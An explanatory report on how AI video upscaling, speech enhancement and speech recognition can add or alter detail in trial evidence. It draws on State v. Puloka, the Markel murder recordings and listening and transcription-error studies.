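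The question of where new pixels come from drew wide public attention in November 2021, at the Wisconsin trial of Kyle Rittenhouse, who had shot three men, two fatally, during unrest in Kenosha. A prosecutor wanted to enlarge video on an iPad by pinching the screen. The defense objected that Apple's software would use artificial intelligence to add material the camera had not recorded. Judge Bruce Schroeder put the burden on the prosecution to show otherwise and allowed only a short recess to find an expert, so the prosecutor showed the video without zooming in. Schroeder later admitted enlarged stills after an examiner from the state crime laboratory testified about making them. The jury acquitted Rittenhouse.

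Commentators mocked the objection, and it was probably mistaken about the iPad, since ordinary zooming relies on interpolation. But it was sensible to raise, because a lawyer can't tell by looking at a screen whether the device interpolates new pixels or predicts them. Schroeder's handling of the objection set no standard that another judge could use.

### The ten-second video in *State v. Puloka*

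On September 26, 2021, Joshua Puloka shot and killed three people outside a sports bar in Des Moines, Washington. Puloka claimed self-defense, and his lawyers said a bystander's phone video would show him trying to calm things down. The video was about ten seconds long, blurry and low-resolution. KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video in Des Moines sports bar* reports that the witness who filmed it first shared it on Snapchat. If the exhibit came from the app rather than the phone, compression may have removed detail before any expert saw it.

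Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* notes that the unaltered video was already in evidence. The defense also wanted to show the jury an enhanced version. Its expert, Brian Racherbaeumer, had processed the video with Topaz Video AI, a commercial upscaler, and then with Premiere Pro, Adobe's editing program. The prosecution objected, and Judge LeRoy McCullough of King County Superior Court held a hearing.

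Racherbaeumer, a videographer and filmmaker, testified that Topaz had added sharpness, definition and smoother edges where the source was fuzzy and blocky. Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka* describes Racherbaeumer as candid about having no forensic training. Racherbaeumer did not know which videos the developers had trained the model on, whether it used generative AI, or whether forensic analysts used it. Racherbaeumer also agreed that its algorithms were opaque and proprietary.

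The prosecution called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst who had testified about as often for defendants as for the state. Fredericks said that Topaz had increased the number of pixels in each frame about sixteenfold using a method that no forensic video expert had reviewed. Objects in the enhanced version had changed shape and color.

Topaz had also removed compression artifacts, which may look like an improvement but deprived the analyst of information. The phone stored some frames whole and others only as changes from neighboring frames. An analyst who can tell them apart knows which frames are weak evidence of a small movement. Fredericks testified that nobody could tell them apart after the enhancement, and that accepted forensic analysis of the video had become impossible.

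Fredericks contrasted Topaz with the resizing methods that forensic analysts have used for decades. The simplest, nearest neighbor, copies the closest recorded pixel into each new position, so the enlargement is visibly blocky and nobody mistakes it for a finer recording. Analysts can repeat this method in several standard programs, as they can bilinear and bicubic interpolation. Fredericks also cited the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which publishes guidance for forensic examiners. SWGDE had warned that with machine learning "it can be challenging to identify what processes were applied" and to replicate them.

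### McCullough's three grounds

On March 29, 2024, McCullough excluded the enhanced video. The first ground was *Frye*. AI enhancement of video for a criminal trial was novel, so the defense had to show that the relevant scientific community generally accepted it. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* observes that Topaz's commercial success in film and video production did not persuade the judge. McCullough held that the relevant community was forensic video analysts, who had not peer-reviewed the tool, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. The defense had offered no appeal decision or publication in support of such evidence.

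The second and third grounds were Washington's Evidence Rules (ER) 702, on expert testimony, and 403, on unfair prejudice and confusion. Both correspond to the federal rules of the same numbers. In *When AI Invents the Pixels*, Resch quotes McCullough's finding that the video "does not show with integrity what actually happened". The judge wrote that the video used opaque methods to show what the model "thinks" should be there. McCullough also feared a "trial within a trial" about how the model worked.

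The worry about prejudice is reasonable, though it is based more on judgment than on measurement. A researcher quoted by CU Boulder thinks people are so used to trusting technology that they will believe even a poor image once someone has run it through AI.

The exclusion hurt the defense less than it might have, because a second defense expert could still base testimony on the source video and the ruling did not stop the lawyers from enlarging it by an accepted method. The jury saw the original and convicted Puloka on May 2, 2024. Kent Reporter's *SeaTac man sentenced to life in 2021 Des Moines triple murder* gives the sentence as life without parole.

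### An unvalidated tool, or AI enhancement as such?

Most of the ruling concerns gaps in the proof. The witness could not explain the software, the defense had no validation tests, and the profession had not studied the tool. Another party could fill all of these gaps with a forensic examiner, a version of the software that does not change, and published error rates on comparable footage.

McCullough also found that the tool had "created false image detail", according to Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction*. A better-qualified witness could not have fixed that problem, because it was in the image itself. However, the finding covers only one program and one video. Nobody at the hearing appears to have measured how often Topaz gets a detail wrong, so the case provides no error rate.

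Some reasons that commentators repeat, such as the sixteenfold increase in pixels, are weaker than they sound. Resch suggests asking an expert on cross-examination whether the software creates about fifteen new pixels for every one the camera recorded. A forensic analyst who enlarges a frame four times in each direction with bicubic interpolation would have to give the same answer. The methods differ because the AI upscaler uses other people's videos. The brand of software doesn't reliably distinguish them either, since Premiere Pro, which Racherbaeumer used for the second step, was among the programs that Fredericks named as approved.

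Resch notes that some AI tools give different results on different runs, which is a serious defect in evidence. But a reproducible result can still be false, since a program could add the same nonexistent knife to a person's hand on every run. Interpolation deserves its acceptance because it is repeatable and also uses only information from the recording.

The choice of community nearly decided the *Frye* question. Filmmakers judge whether a picture looks good, so McCullough was right not to defer to them. Forensic analysts care about accuracy, but they are a small profession with established methods, and a *Frye* court that waits for their approval may exclude a well-tested tool for years. The court could also have looked to the researchers who build and test upscalers, whose published measurements of false detail would have supported the same result. Under federal Rule 702, acceptance by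 a profession is one of several factors, and a judge could admit a tool on strong test results alone.

*Puloka*, though novel, also fits older Washington law. Kennedy approved the enhancement in *Hayden* because it removed information from the image and added none, whereas a tool that fills frames with predicted detail adds information. *Saibu* is harder to reconcile with *Puloka*, because the California court counted wide availability in Photoshop's favor, while McCullough gave Topaz's popularity no weight.

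### Rulings since *Puloka*

*Puloka* is a trial court's ruling and does not bind other courts. Resch, writing in December 2025, knew of no appeal court that had reversed it and no published American decision that had approved generative AI-enhanced video as trial evidence. One well-known ruling is too few to call a trend, and most trial rulings are never published, so other judges may have admitted such videos without it becoming widely known. In *State v. Horcasitas* (Arizona, 2025), a judge watched an AI-generated likeness of a dead man at sentencing, but nobody presented that video as a recording.

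Lack of disclosure may explain part of the silence. *Digital Parallel Construction* argues that police and prosecutors have reason to play down AI processing, because disclosing it exposes an identification to challenge. The article is written for the defense side and offers only a motive, but prosecutors have left enhancement undisclosed before, as *Saibu* shows. Resch advises defense lawyers to demand the software version, the settings, the logs and any other versions that the examiner made. The other versions matter because an examiner who tries ten settings and keeps the image that looks most like a gun is selecting the evidence as well as enhancing it.

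Resch also warns against a simple objection under the best evidence rule, because a prosecutor can answer that the original is available and the enhanced clip is merely a duplicate or a visual aid. Resch would argue instead that a clip with generated detail is not a duplicate, and that even a visual aid must fairly represent what it is offered to show. As far as Resch's survey shows, no appeal court has yet tested that argument on AI video. The argument matters more for everyday cases than the rest of *Puloka*, because a lawyer is more likely to call a sharpened clip an aid than to defend it as science.

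Vendors of rival products say courts are already more receptive to methods that give the same output every time. HackerNoon's *When AI Enhancement Becomes Evidence*, a promotional account of one company's "deterministic" reconstruction, describes independent analysts obtaining identical results and experts using the images to interpret the source footage, which remained the evidence. The company's account of its own success would need to be confirmed by the ruling itself. Newman (2024), in *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence*, reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section, who have less at stake, supported McCullough's decision but thought courts might accept similar technology once it had improved and gained wider acceptance.

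## How AI noise removal and voice separation change speech

Courts have been less wary of processed sound than of processed pictures. Fraser, Aubanel and colleagues write in *Forensic Speech Enhancement* (2024) that most jurisdictions now routinely admit enhanced audio. Practitioners must report the techniques they used but need not show that the speech became clearer. These techniques range from filters that reduce a steady hum to models that replace the recorded voice with a generated one. All of them can change a word, because the sounds that distinguish one word from another are often among the faintest in a recording.

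### Speech on a spectrogram

Many enhancement programs work on a spectrogram, which is a picture of sound. Time runs from left to right, frequency runs from low at the bottom to high at the top, and brightness shows how much energy the sound has at each point. To make one, a program cuts the recording into short overlapping slices and calculates the energy of each slice at each frequency, which gives one cell of the picture. With 16,000 samples per second and slices of 512 samples, each slice lasts 32 milliseconds and produces 257 cells, one every 31.25 hertz (cycles per second) from zero to 8,000.

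On a spectrogram, vowels show up as thick, bright bands, mostly in the lower half. Many consonants are much fainter. An *s* is a patch of high-frequency hiss, a *t* is a brief gap and a burst, and an *h* is a breath lasting less than a tenth of a second.

Suppose one of the men in the bar video shouts either "I'll arm you", which is an offer to a friend, or "I'll harm you", which is a threat. The phrases differ only in the *h*. In a typical cell, the vowel might have an energy of 1,000 and the *h* 6, while the traffic averages 10 but rises and falls. A single figure for how noisy the recording is would not show that the vowel is a hundred times as strong as the average noise while the *h* is weaker than it.

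### Subtracting and masking noise

Spectral subtraction is the classic method of noise removal. The program finds a stretch in which nobody speaks, averages the noise at each frequency, and subtracts that average from each short slice of the recording. It sets any negative result to zero and converts what remains back into sound. This works well on steady noise, such as a fan or an engine hum. Traffic noise varies, so subtracting only the average leaves scattered specks of noise that sound like faint, warbling tones. Programs often subtract more than the average to remove these tones.

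Suppose the program subtracts 20, twice the average noise. If the man said "harm" while the traffic was at 8, the cells just before the vowel hold about 14, and the program sets them to zero. The vowel drops only from about 1,010 to 990, so listeners hear a clean "arm". If the man said "arm" as a tire hissed past and the noise jumped to 26, the subtraction leaves 6, which is the energy of a real *h*. Listeners may then hear "harm".

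A neural network can do better because it has learned the patterns of speech. Developers mix clean speech with noise and adjust the network until its output closely matches the clean speech. In a common design called masking, the network estimates the share of each cell's energy that is speech, from 0 to 1, and multiplies the cell by that number. For the "harm" cells, the correct share is 6 out of 14, or about 0.43. If the network misclassifies the breath as traffic and assigns 0.05, the *h* almost disappears. If it misclassifies the tire's hiss as a breath and assigns 0.25, the cell's energy falls from 26 to only 6.5, and the program has added a consonant that nobody spoke.

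When a mask removes some of the energy from a noisy recording, what remains can sound like a consonant, because nearly every cell of the spectrogram had energy in it to begin with. A lawyer could still call the mask subtractive, the quality that reassured the court in *Hayden*, because it can't add energy to an empty cell.

### Separating voices

When two people talk at once, the unwanted sound is also speech. With one microphone, a network has to assign each cell to one speaker or divide it between them, using cues such as the pitch of each voice and how smoothly each continues. An *h* has no pitch, so little ties it to either speaker. If the second speaker says "house" just as the first says "arm", the software may move the *h* from the second voice to the first, creating the word "harm" entirely from real recorded speech even though nobody said it.

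Recordings from two or more microphones contain information about where a sound came from. Sound travels about 34 centimeters in a millisecond, so a voice that is 34 centimeters farther from one microphone than from the other reaches it a millisecond later. Software can use these delays to keep sound from one seat and suppress the rest. The improvement comes from measured data, as it does when several video frames are combined. Reflections from walls and tables make the separation harder because they arrive later than the direct sound and from different directions. If the recorder saved only one channel, the software has no delays to compare.

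### Generating a new voice

Generative systems produce new speech, using the recording as a guide, rather than filtering the recording itself. Some are diffusion models like those used for images, except that they start from the noisy speech mixed with random noise. Others convert the recording into a compact description of its speech sounds, clean up the description, and pass it to a vocoder, a network that generates a voice from it.

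In the example, a generative system would tend to produce either a crisp *h* or none. Which one it produces depends partly on which sequences of sounds were common in its training data, and "I'll harm you" is probably more common than "I'll arm you". If it produced the *h*, a listener who might have been unsure about the noisy original would hear a clear threat. Some diffusion systems are also known to add breathing sounds, which is a problem here because the disputed consonant is a breath.

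Rong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *PASE*, distinguish linguistic hallucinations in enhanced speech, which change the speaker's words, from acoustic ones, which change how the speaker sounds. The first kind matters if the words are in dispute, and the second if the speaker's identity is. According to *Are These Even Words?* (2025), hallucinations are virtually absent from predictive systems, which estimate the clean signal directly, as masking does. In generative systems they appear mostly when the input is badly degraded or ambiguous, which is also when courts are most likely to need enhancement.

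### Speech that sounds better and is harder to understand

A recording can sound cleaner without being more intelligible. Quality is how pleasant and noise-free the speech sounds, and intelligibility is how many of the words a listener gets right. Removing noise from the gaps between words improves quality but not intelligibility, and removing a faint consonant along with the noise makes the speech less intelligible.

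*Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) measured both. The study used 30 recordings of English sentences, averaging 11 seconds each, with noise that had between a tenth and almost twice the energy of the speech. Twenty people transcribed clean, noisy and enhanced versions, which they could pause and replay. Word accuracy in the table is 100 percent minus the word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. Software produced the scores in the other two columns. ESTOI predicts intelligibility by comparing the audio with the clean original, and SCOREQ rates quality from 1 to 5.

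| Version | Listeners' word accuracy | Predicted intelligibility (ESTOI) | Quality (SCOREQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.1% | – | 4.59 |
| Noisy, no enhancement | 85.6% | 56.0% | 1.91 |
| NCSN++M (predictive) | 81.2% | 73.1% | 2.80 |
| SE-Mamba (predictive) | 77.7% | 72.1% | 3.07 |
| StoRM (hybrid) | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3.17 |
| SB-SGMSE+ (hybrid) | 76.1% | 74.2% | 3.04 |
| SGMSE+ (generative) | 69.0% | 71.0% | 3.46 |

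All five systems made the speech harder to understand, even though the predicted intelligibility rose for every one. SGMSE+ had the best quality score but raised the listeners' error rate the most, from 14 to 31 percent. A vendor could therefore quote a large, correctly calculated gain in "intelligibility" for software that made people mishear more words.

The study was small, so the order of the middle three systems may be chance. All five also shared a training dataset, and broader training might help. But the direction of the result agrees with earlier research that de Oliveira and colleagues cite, which traced most of the harm to distortions the software introduced rather than the noise it left behind. People have far more practice listening through noise than through the artifacts of a neural network. The same research found that mixing some of the noisy original back into the enhanced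 version can help, so leaving some hiss in a recording may help the jury.

Rong and colleagues tested more systems, including a commercial one, on 1,000 artificially degraded samples, some with noise about three times as strong as the speech. They measured errors with a speech recognizer instead of human listeners. Its word error rate was 2.60 percent on the clean speech and 14.35 percent on the noisy speech. After Adobe's Enhance Speech V2, a popular podcast tool, processed the noisy speech, the rate rose to 21.32 percent, or about one word in five. With three generative research systems, it was 30.13, 36.58 and 45.94 percent. Yet Adobe's output received an automatic quality score of 4.09, higher than the clean originals' 3.26.

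Four of the six systems also made the speakers less recognizable than the noise had, as measured on a scale where 1 means that the speaker sounds the same as in the clean recording. The noisy speech scored 0.77, Adobe's output 0.60 and the worst system's 0.42.

The other two systems scored 0.80 on voices, slightly better than the noisy speech. They also lowered the WER, to 9.93 percent for TF-GridNet, a predictive network, and 7.49 percent for PASE, Rong and colleagues' generative system. PASE starts from a model that has learned the patterns of speech by filling in hidden stretches of audio, and the team trained that model further to ignore noise. When they trained the same network without that initial learning, its WER was 38.62 percent instead of 7.62. Generative enhancement can therefore invent words less often than most of these systems did.

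These gains may not carry over to a courtroom. Rong and colleagues created the test samples by the same procedure as the training samples, which favors the systems they trained themselves. A recognizer is also an imperfect substitute for a juror. In de Oliveira and colleagues' experiment, SE-Mamba's processing raised one weak recognizer's accuracy from 58.2 to 72.7 percent but lowered that of human listeners. Even in the best result, about one word in thirteen was wrong.

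Scores for individual speech sounds can also be misleading. On a measure of how closely the sequence of sounds matches the clean original, Adobe's output scored 0.85 and the noisy input 0.63, yet the recognizer got more words wrong in Adobe's output. In such a score, an *h* is only one sound among dozens, even when much depends on it.

Ordinary listening tests can miss changed words. *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (2025) reports on a contest for enhancement software in which listeners preferred some generative systems to the best predictive one. They rated only overall quality, without the original for comparison, so natural-sounding speech with the wrong words could score well. The organizers also found signs that generative systems depend on the language of their training data, which was mostly English. The Spanish lines in the bar video might therefore come out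 worse than the English ones, and an examiner who speaks no Spanish would be less likely to notice.

### Why covert recordings are harder

Most research on enhancement concerns uses such as calls, hearing aids and broadcasts. Fraser and colleagues, a group of linguists and audio engineers, give several reasons why methods that work for those uses do worse on recordings made by a hidden microphone or a bystander's phone.

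Forensic recordings differ from broadcast recordings first in the sound itself. A broadcaster puts a good microphone close to the speaker, while a police recorder may sit in a bag under a table. Enhancement works best when the speech is already much stronger than the noise, but listeners can usually follow such speech without it. It also removes a steady hum better than it removes music or other voices. Forensic recordings vary so much from case to case that developers have no typical example to train on.

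People under surveillance also speak differently from newsreaders. They whisper, shout, move around, interrupt each other and use slang or dialect. Such talk can be hard to follow even in a good recording, so perfect noise removal would not make all of it clear.

In Fraser and colleagues' view, the most important difference is that nobody knows for certain what the speakers in a criminal case said. The words are in dispute, and there is no correct version to check the enhanced audio against. A sound engineer restoring a broadcast can usually find out what the words are, and only has to make them sound better. If the software turns "arm" into "harm", the engineer can hear the mistake and undo it.

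Fraser and colleagues support their argument with earlier studies and some informal experiments, but they don't measure how often enhancement fails on covert recordings. De Oliveira and colleagues' results make the argument more convincing, since listeners lost words even with complete sentences and moderate noise. Fraser and colleagues still see a role for enhancement, and propose that specialists handle it together with transcription. They would leave these specialists free to conclude that the words can't be recovered and to recommend that the court exclude the recording.

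They also say that well-qualified experts often decline forensic work or express little confidence in the results, so people who may not fully understand their tools end up meeting the demand for confident answers.

### The JonBenét Ramsey call

Enhancement can also convince people that a recording contains certain words, even when it has not made those words any clearer. A 2016 film about the unsolved 1996 murder of JonBenét Ramsey, a six-year-old American beauty queen, played an "enhanced" version of the end of the emergency call that reported her missing. Investigators in the film appeared to discover four phrases in the call that implicated her family.

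*'Enhancing' forensic audio can mislead juries in criminal trials* (Fraser, 2019) describes an experiment with this audio. Half of the 78 listeners heard the film's original version and half heard the enhanced one. At first they were told nothing about what it was. Nobody in either group heard anything like any of the four phrases, and most did not hear speech at all.

The listeners then received a transcript of the phrases, and nearly half now said they could hear at least one. The transcript had primed them, and the enhancement strengthened this effect. 63 percent of those who heard the enhanced version accepted more of the phrases and did so more confidently, compared with 24 percent of those who heard the original.

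This would be a success for enhancement if the transcript were right, but Fraser thinks it was probably wrong. The phrases seem to have come from police officers who listened to a cassette copy in the 1990s, and the noises were probably the operator typing. Nobody has proved that, and the film's "original" may have been a processed copy. Whether or not the noises were typing, in the first step of the experiment nobody who listened to the enhanced version without the transcript heard any of the phrases.

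The exact percentages are uncertain because each half had about 39 people, but the gap is large. The result undermines the test Australian courts apply, in which jurors listen to the enhanced version and use it if it sounds clearer. Enhancement had removed some of the noise that might have made listeners doubt the transcript.

### Wave Sciences and the Markel murder

In 2024, the BBC's *AI's solution to the 'cocktail party problem' used in court* reported that voice separation by Wave Sciences, an American company, was central to convictions in a murder case. The article doesn't name the case, but the details match the killing of Dan Markel, a Florida law professor who was shot in 2014 after a bitter divorce. *Day 4*, from the Dan Markel Case Archive, an unofficial collection of court records, lists the company's founder, James Keith McElveen, as a witness at a 2025 trial in the case.

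In April 2016 an undercover FBI agent posing as a blackmailer approached Markel's former mother-in-law, Donna Adelson. Two days later her son Charlie met Katherine Magbanua in a noisy Miami restaurant, where agents filmed them with a camera and recorder hidden in a bag. Prosecutors accused Magbanua of being the link to the hired killers.

McElveen told the BBC that the software works out where each sound came from and suppresses anything that could not have come from the speaker's seat. When the only material is a very noisy recording, McElveen called the results "stunning" but admitted that they are not "crystal clear". The company also says that its software performs as well as the human ear with only two microphones, and that government laboratories have run a series of tests on it. The BBC gives no error rates from those tests. *Software Enhances Audio Processing* (Lum, 2025), a trade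 report, also relies on the company's own account for the claim that the product can pick one voice out of a crowded room.

The BBC writes that the audio went from inadmissible to a pivotal piece of evidence. If this refers to the restaurant recording, it is wrong to call the audio inadmissible. WTXL's *Magbanua jury to hear enhanced FBI audio* reports that prosecutors had played the original at Magbanua's first trial in 2019, where jurors had difficulty hearing it and could not agree on a verdict.

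Before the retrial, Magbanua's lawyers asked the court to exclude the enhanced recording, according to WFSU's *Magbanua's retrial in Dan Markel murder case will go forward May 16* (2022). Judge Robert Wheeler let the jury have both the original and the enhanced version, but without the subtitles prosecutors had added. The jury convicted Magbanua in May 2022.

In October 2023 Judge Stephen Everett made the same two rulings for Charlie Adelson's trial. Florida Politics' *On Dan Markel's 51st birthday, new judge makes pivotal rulings* reports the arguments, though its courtroom reporter belonged to a group campaigning on Markel's behalf. The defense objected that enhancement had made Adelson's half of the conversation easier to hear but left most of Magbanua's indiscernible. The prosecution replied that Magbanua had said little and jurors from the 2022 trial had found the recording compelling.

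ABA Journal's *Restaurant recording allowed in dentist's trial for allegedly ordering murder* reports a second defense objection, that jurors could not understand one of Adelson's remarks without hearing what came before it. Neither the company nor the FBI had been able to enhance about 30 minutes of earlier conversation, so the usable part began abruptly with Adelson saying, "If they had any evidence, we would have already gone to the airport." Everett admitted the recording despite the objection.

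The two judges decided that juries could hear the recording. The reported arguments were about audibility and missing context, not how often the software deletes or alters words. The meaning of the conversation also remained in dispute after the sound was made clearer. ABA Journal's *What is in the audio that led prosecutors to charge dentist* reported that when prosecutors charged Adelson, defense lawyers said the enhanced recording exonerated both clients.

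The software's improved audio may not be why the second jury convicted after the first deadlocked. A retrial can differ from the first trial in many ways, and the prosecution's report of what jurors said is secondhand. *Florida appeals court upholds Charlie Adelson's conviction in Dan Markel murder-for-hire case* (Wootson, 2026) reports that the appeal court rejected all of Adelson's arguments in July 2026. That decision does not establish the software's accuracy, because appeal courts review legal rulings and do not test software.

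Keeping the transcript out was probably the most useful safeguard. Wheeler's reason was that neither speaker would vouch for its accuracy, so the jurors had to decide for themselves what they heard. A better reason comes from the Ramsey experiment, where the combination of enhanced audio and suggested words misled people. But the protection was incomplete, because a legal blogger had already analyzed the transcript online in 2022.

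### What the SWGDE guidance requires

The main American guidance is SWGDE's *Best Practices for the Enhancement of Digital Audio*. The cover of version 2.0, from July 2023, still describes it as a draft for comment. The guidance is voluntary, and Fraser and colleagues think practitioners have little incentive to follow such guidelines because clients often care more about getting the audio admitted than about scientific rigor.

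The guidance tells examiners to leave the source recording unchanged and process a working copy. If an earlier copy of the recording may exist, they should ask for it. They must record every process, setting, software version and time segment in enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. The repeated result need only be "perceptually consistent", meaning it sounds the same. They should test proprietary software before using it and compare the output with the input at each stage. After resting their ears, they should compare the final result with the unprocessed original. If the recording is in a language they don't know, they should consider consulting a fluent speaker. If someone will use the recording to identify a speaker, examiners should avoid any process that affects the identification.

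Examiners should listen to the residue, the sound that a filter has removed, to make sure it contains no speech. In the bar video, this might reveal the missing *h* of "harm". But the residue contains only what the software took out, so it would not reveal that the *h* in a false "harm" was really the sound of a tire. The check is even less useful with a generative system, because the output is a new waveform, and subtracting it from the original leaves a mixture of the original voice and the generated one.

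SWGDE warns in its guidance that enhancement may not make speech more intelligible, that listeners will disagree about whether it has, and that automatic measures may not work on forensic audio. The guidance lists trained neural networks, alongside conventional filters, as options for street noise and overlapping voices, but it sets no separate test for false speech sounds and doesn't require a trial with listeners who don't know the case. It instructs the examiner to begin by reading the client's account of what the recording contains, and the examiner later judges the result by ear.

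## How speech recognition makes a transcript, and the errors it makes

After any cleaning of the sound, the next step is usually to make a transcript, which software does much faster than people. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) reports that people take four to ten times the length of a recording to transcribe it. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking of 86 systems as it stood in March 2026. The most accurate system on short English clips worked 525 times as fast as the recording plays, or about seven seconds for an hour of speech. The output has sentences and punctuation and looks like a typist's work, but the software produces it differently and so makes different mistakes.

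### Sound and expectation

Older ASR systems had three separate parts. An acoustic model matched the audio to speech sounds, a pronunciation model matched those sounds to spellings, and a language model estimated which words were likely to follow one another. Most current systems are "end-to-end", meaning that a single network learns all three jobs at once from recordings paired with transcripts. OpenAI trained Whisper, a widely used example, on 680,000 hours of audio.

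Many of these networks have two halves. An encoder turns the sound into a series of numbers that describe it. A decoder then writes the text one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates how probable every possible next word is, given both the encoder's numbers and the text so far:

P(words | sound) = P(word 1 | sound) × P(word 2 | sound, word 1) × P(word 3 | sound, words 1 and 2) × …

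An older formula, from the days of separate parts, makes the balance easier to see:

P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

The first factor on the right measures how well the words account for the sound, and the second measures how common those words are in the language. An end-to-end network learns something close to both in training but doesn't calculate them separately.

Suppose the man in the bar video said "I'll arm you", and that "I'll harm you" is 20 times as common in the training data. On a clean recording, the sound might fit "arm" 1,000 times better than "harm". The odds are 1,000 to 20, or 50 to 1, in favor of the right word. If traffic covers the start of the word, the sound might fit "arm" only twice as well, and the odds become 10 to 1 in favor of "harm". If the traffic hides the difference completely, they rise to 20 to 1. The software therefore gives the wrong word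 the highest probability when the recording contains the least evidence about which word was said.

One error can also cause the next, because the decoder's choice of each word depends partly on the words it has already chosen. In one of Harrington and colleagues' recordings, "he's getting towards his thirties" was transcribed as "it's going to all just us that".

Competition on average accuracy encourages developers to build systems that rely on knowledge of likely sentences. At least six of the ten most accurate systems that Srivastav and colleagues list for short English clips have a decoder built from a large language model first trained on written text. The best system with a simpler decoder, which labels each slice of sound without using the words already written, ranked 34th. Knowledge of likely sentences helps software get more words right on average, but it also makes the remaining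 errors read like things people say.

### What the word error rate counts

Developers usually report accuracy as a WER, which they calculate by comparing the software's transcript with a correct one made by people:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of words the software substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. The rate can exceed 100 percent if the software inserts enough words.

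Harrington and colleagues illustrate the main weakness with a four-word sentence, "I was at home".

| Software's transcript | Kind of error | WER |
|---|---|---|
| He was at home | One substitution | 25% |
| I was home | One deletion | 25% |
| I was not at home | One insertion | 25% |

If the sentence is a suspect's alibi, the deletion is harmless, but the substitution makes it someone else's alibi and the insertion turns it into an admission. Researchers have devised scores that compare meanings instead of words, but these are hard to interpret and depend just as much on context.

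The usual scoring rules also ignore some differences that matter. Srivastav and colleagues, for example, remove punctuation, capital letters and fillers such as "um" before comparing transcripts. A transcript that turned *no lo maté* ("I didn't kill him") into *no, lo maté* ("No, I killed him") would therefore have an error rate of zero. So would one that dropped a long "um" before a suspect's answer to a detective. Scoring can also penalise harmless differences. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) found that systems did badly on WER when they wrote "23" for an air traffic controller's "two three", though this would not have misled a pilot.

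### Errors in clear speech

Harrington and colleagues, three linguists, studied the errors themselves. They used about five minutes of conversation from each of 13 men aged 19 to 29, from Bradford and Leicester in England. Each man wore a microphone at his neck in a quiet room, and the linguists cut the extracts so that each had only one speaker. This made the audio better than most recordings in criminal cases. The linguists transcribed the extracts with CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper whose developers had adapted it to write down exactly what people say and to hallucinate less. It had an average WER of 6.67 percent on the March 2026 leaderboard.

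In this test it made 1,341 errors, affecting about 10 percent of the content. Substitutions made up 59 percent of them, deletions 37 percent and insertions about 4 percent. One deletion removed eleven seconds of speech, or around 50 words, while some others removed only a stammer or an "a".

The linguists then judged each substitution in context and found that 88.5 percent had lost the original meaning. About half of all the substitutions made no sense, such as "You sport less time" for "You support Leicester", and a careful reader would probably notice those. But 26.5 percent had lost the original meaning while making sense and sounding like what the man had said. Examples of sensible sentences with the wrong meaning include "I didn't look at that" for "I did look at that" and "When did you come in?" for "When's he coming?"

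Harrington and colleagues do not give a rate for these convincing errors, but their percentages allow a rough estimate. Fifty-nine percent of 1,341 is about 790 substitutions, and 26.5 percent of those is about 210. The recordings totalled 65 minutes, so the software made a plausible, similar-sounding error that changed the meaning about once every 19 seconds.

Most of these errors would not matter in most cases. "It's just where you live" became "It's just the way you live", which changes the meaning but is unlikely to lead to a conviction. The judgments were also partly subjective, the speakers were all young men with regional accents, and CrisperWhisper's developers have since released a new version. On the other hand, the linguists made their correct transcripts by editing the software's output, and they missed several errors in the first rounds of checking. Any errors they never caught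 would make the true number higher. They also counted a run of wrong words as one error where it replaced a single phrase, so "summer's" written as "some of us" was one error in their count but would be three in a standard WER.

The errors often affected words that matter to an investigation. Pronouns were the kind of word most often replaced with another, probably because people pronounce them so faintly. Seventeen times the software swapped one pronoun for another in an otherwise correct passage, as when "both of us" became "both of you". It got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16 and "Leicester" 8 times out of 13. A reader who had seen "Bradford" transcribed correctly several times would have little reason to suspect that "Brazil", a few lines later, should also be "Bradford".

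In another 69 passages, the linguists could not reliably tell what the man had said. The software supplied words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking that anyone had spoken. None of the 69 is in the count of 1,341, because there was no correct version to compare them with. Sabatino complained of human transcripts full of "indiscernibles", but an "indiscernible" at least shows a judge where to listen. In the bar video, a typist would mark the passages most likely to be disputed as indiscernible, while this software would usually supply words for them.

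### Indistinct recordings

The best-known tests on poor audio are now dated, but they show how much recording quality matters. In *Does Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) Have a Role in the Transcription* (2022), the phonetician Debbie Loakes tested systems on 44 seconds of a band rehearsal, recorded on an iPhone. Four people spoke at various distances from the phone, over each other and over instruments. One speaker confirmed the words, so Loakes had a reliable transcript of all 116. One system returned an error message. Another, Descript, produced three words and got two right, 1.7 percent of the total. On a clear eight-second recording of one woman, Descript got between 88 and 96 percent of the words right, depending on how strictly one counts.

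Loakes repeated the test with eight systems in *Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio* (2024). Several transcribed the clear recording almost perfectly. Whisper did best on the rehearsal recording, with a WER of 50 percent, while Descript's improved version still got about three quarters of the words wrong. Sonix, a commercial service, transcribed a question about a hand signal as "How are you gonna go through this with the High Court, huh?"

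The results also changed with the file format and the version of Whisper. In June 2023 Whisper's WER was 50 percent on an uncompressed file and 57.6 percent on an MP3 of the same sound. In August it transcribed a phrase about "another big drum fill" correctly from the uncompressed file, but from the MP3 it wrote "What about not being comfortable with my weight?" An earlier version, in March, had produced only 21 words, all correct but all spoken by the woman, so a reader would not have known that three men were also talking.

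People also found the rehearsal difficult to transcribe. In another experiment that Loakes reports, 40 people transcribed a section of the same recording, and the best 11 got between 50 and 62 percent of it right. Whisper's best attempt got half the words right, which was about as good as the weakest of those 11 and better than most of the rest. The comparison is loose because the sections differed, but it suggests that much of the difficulty was in the recording. People can leave a gap when they are unsure, though, whereas more than a quarter of the 80 words in Whisper's best attempt were wrong.

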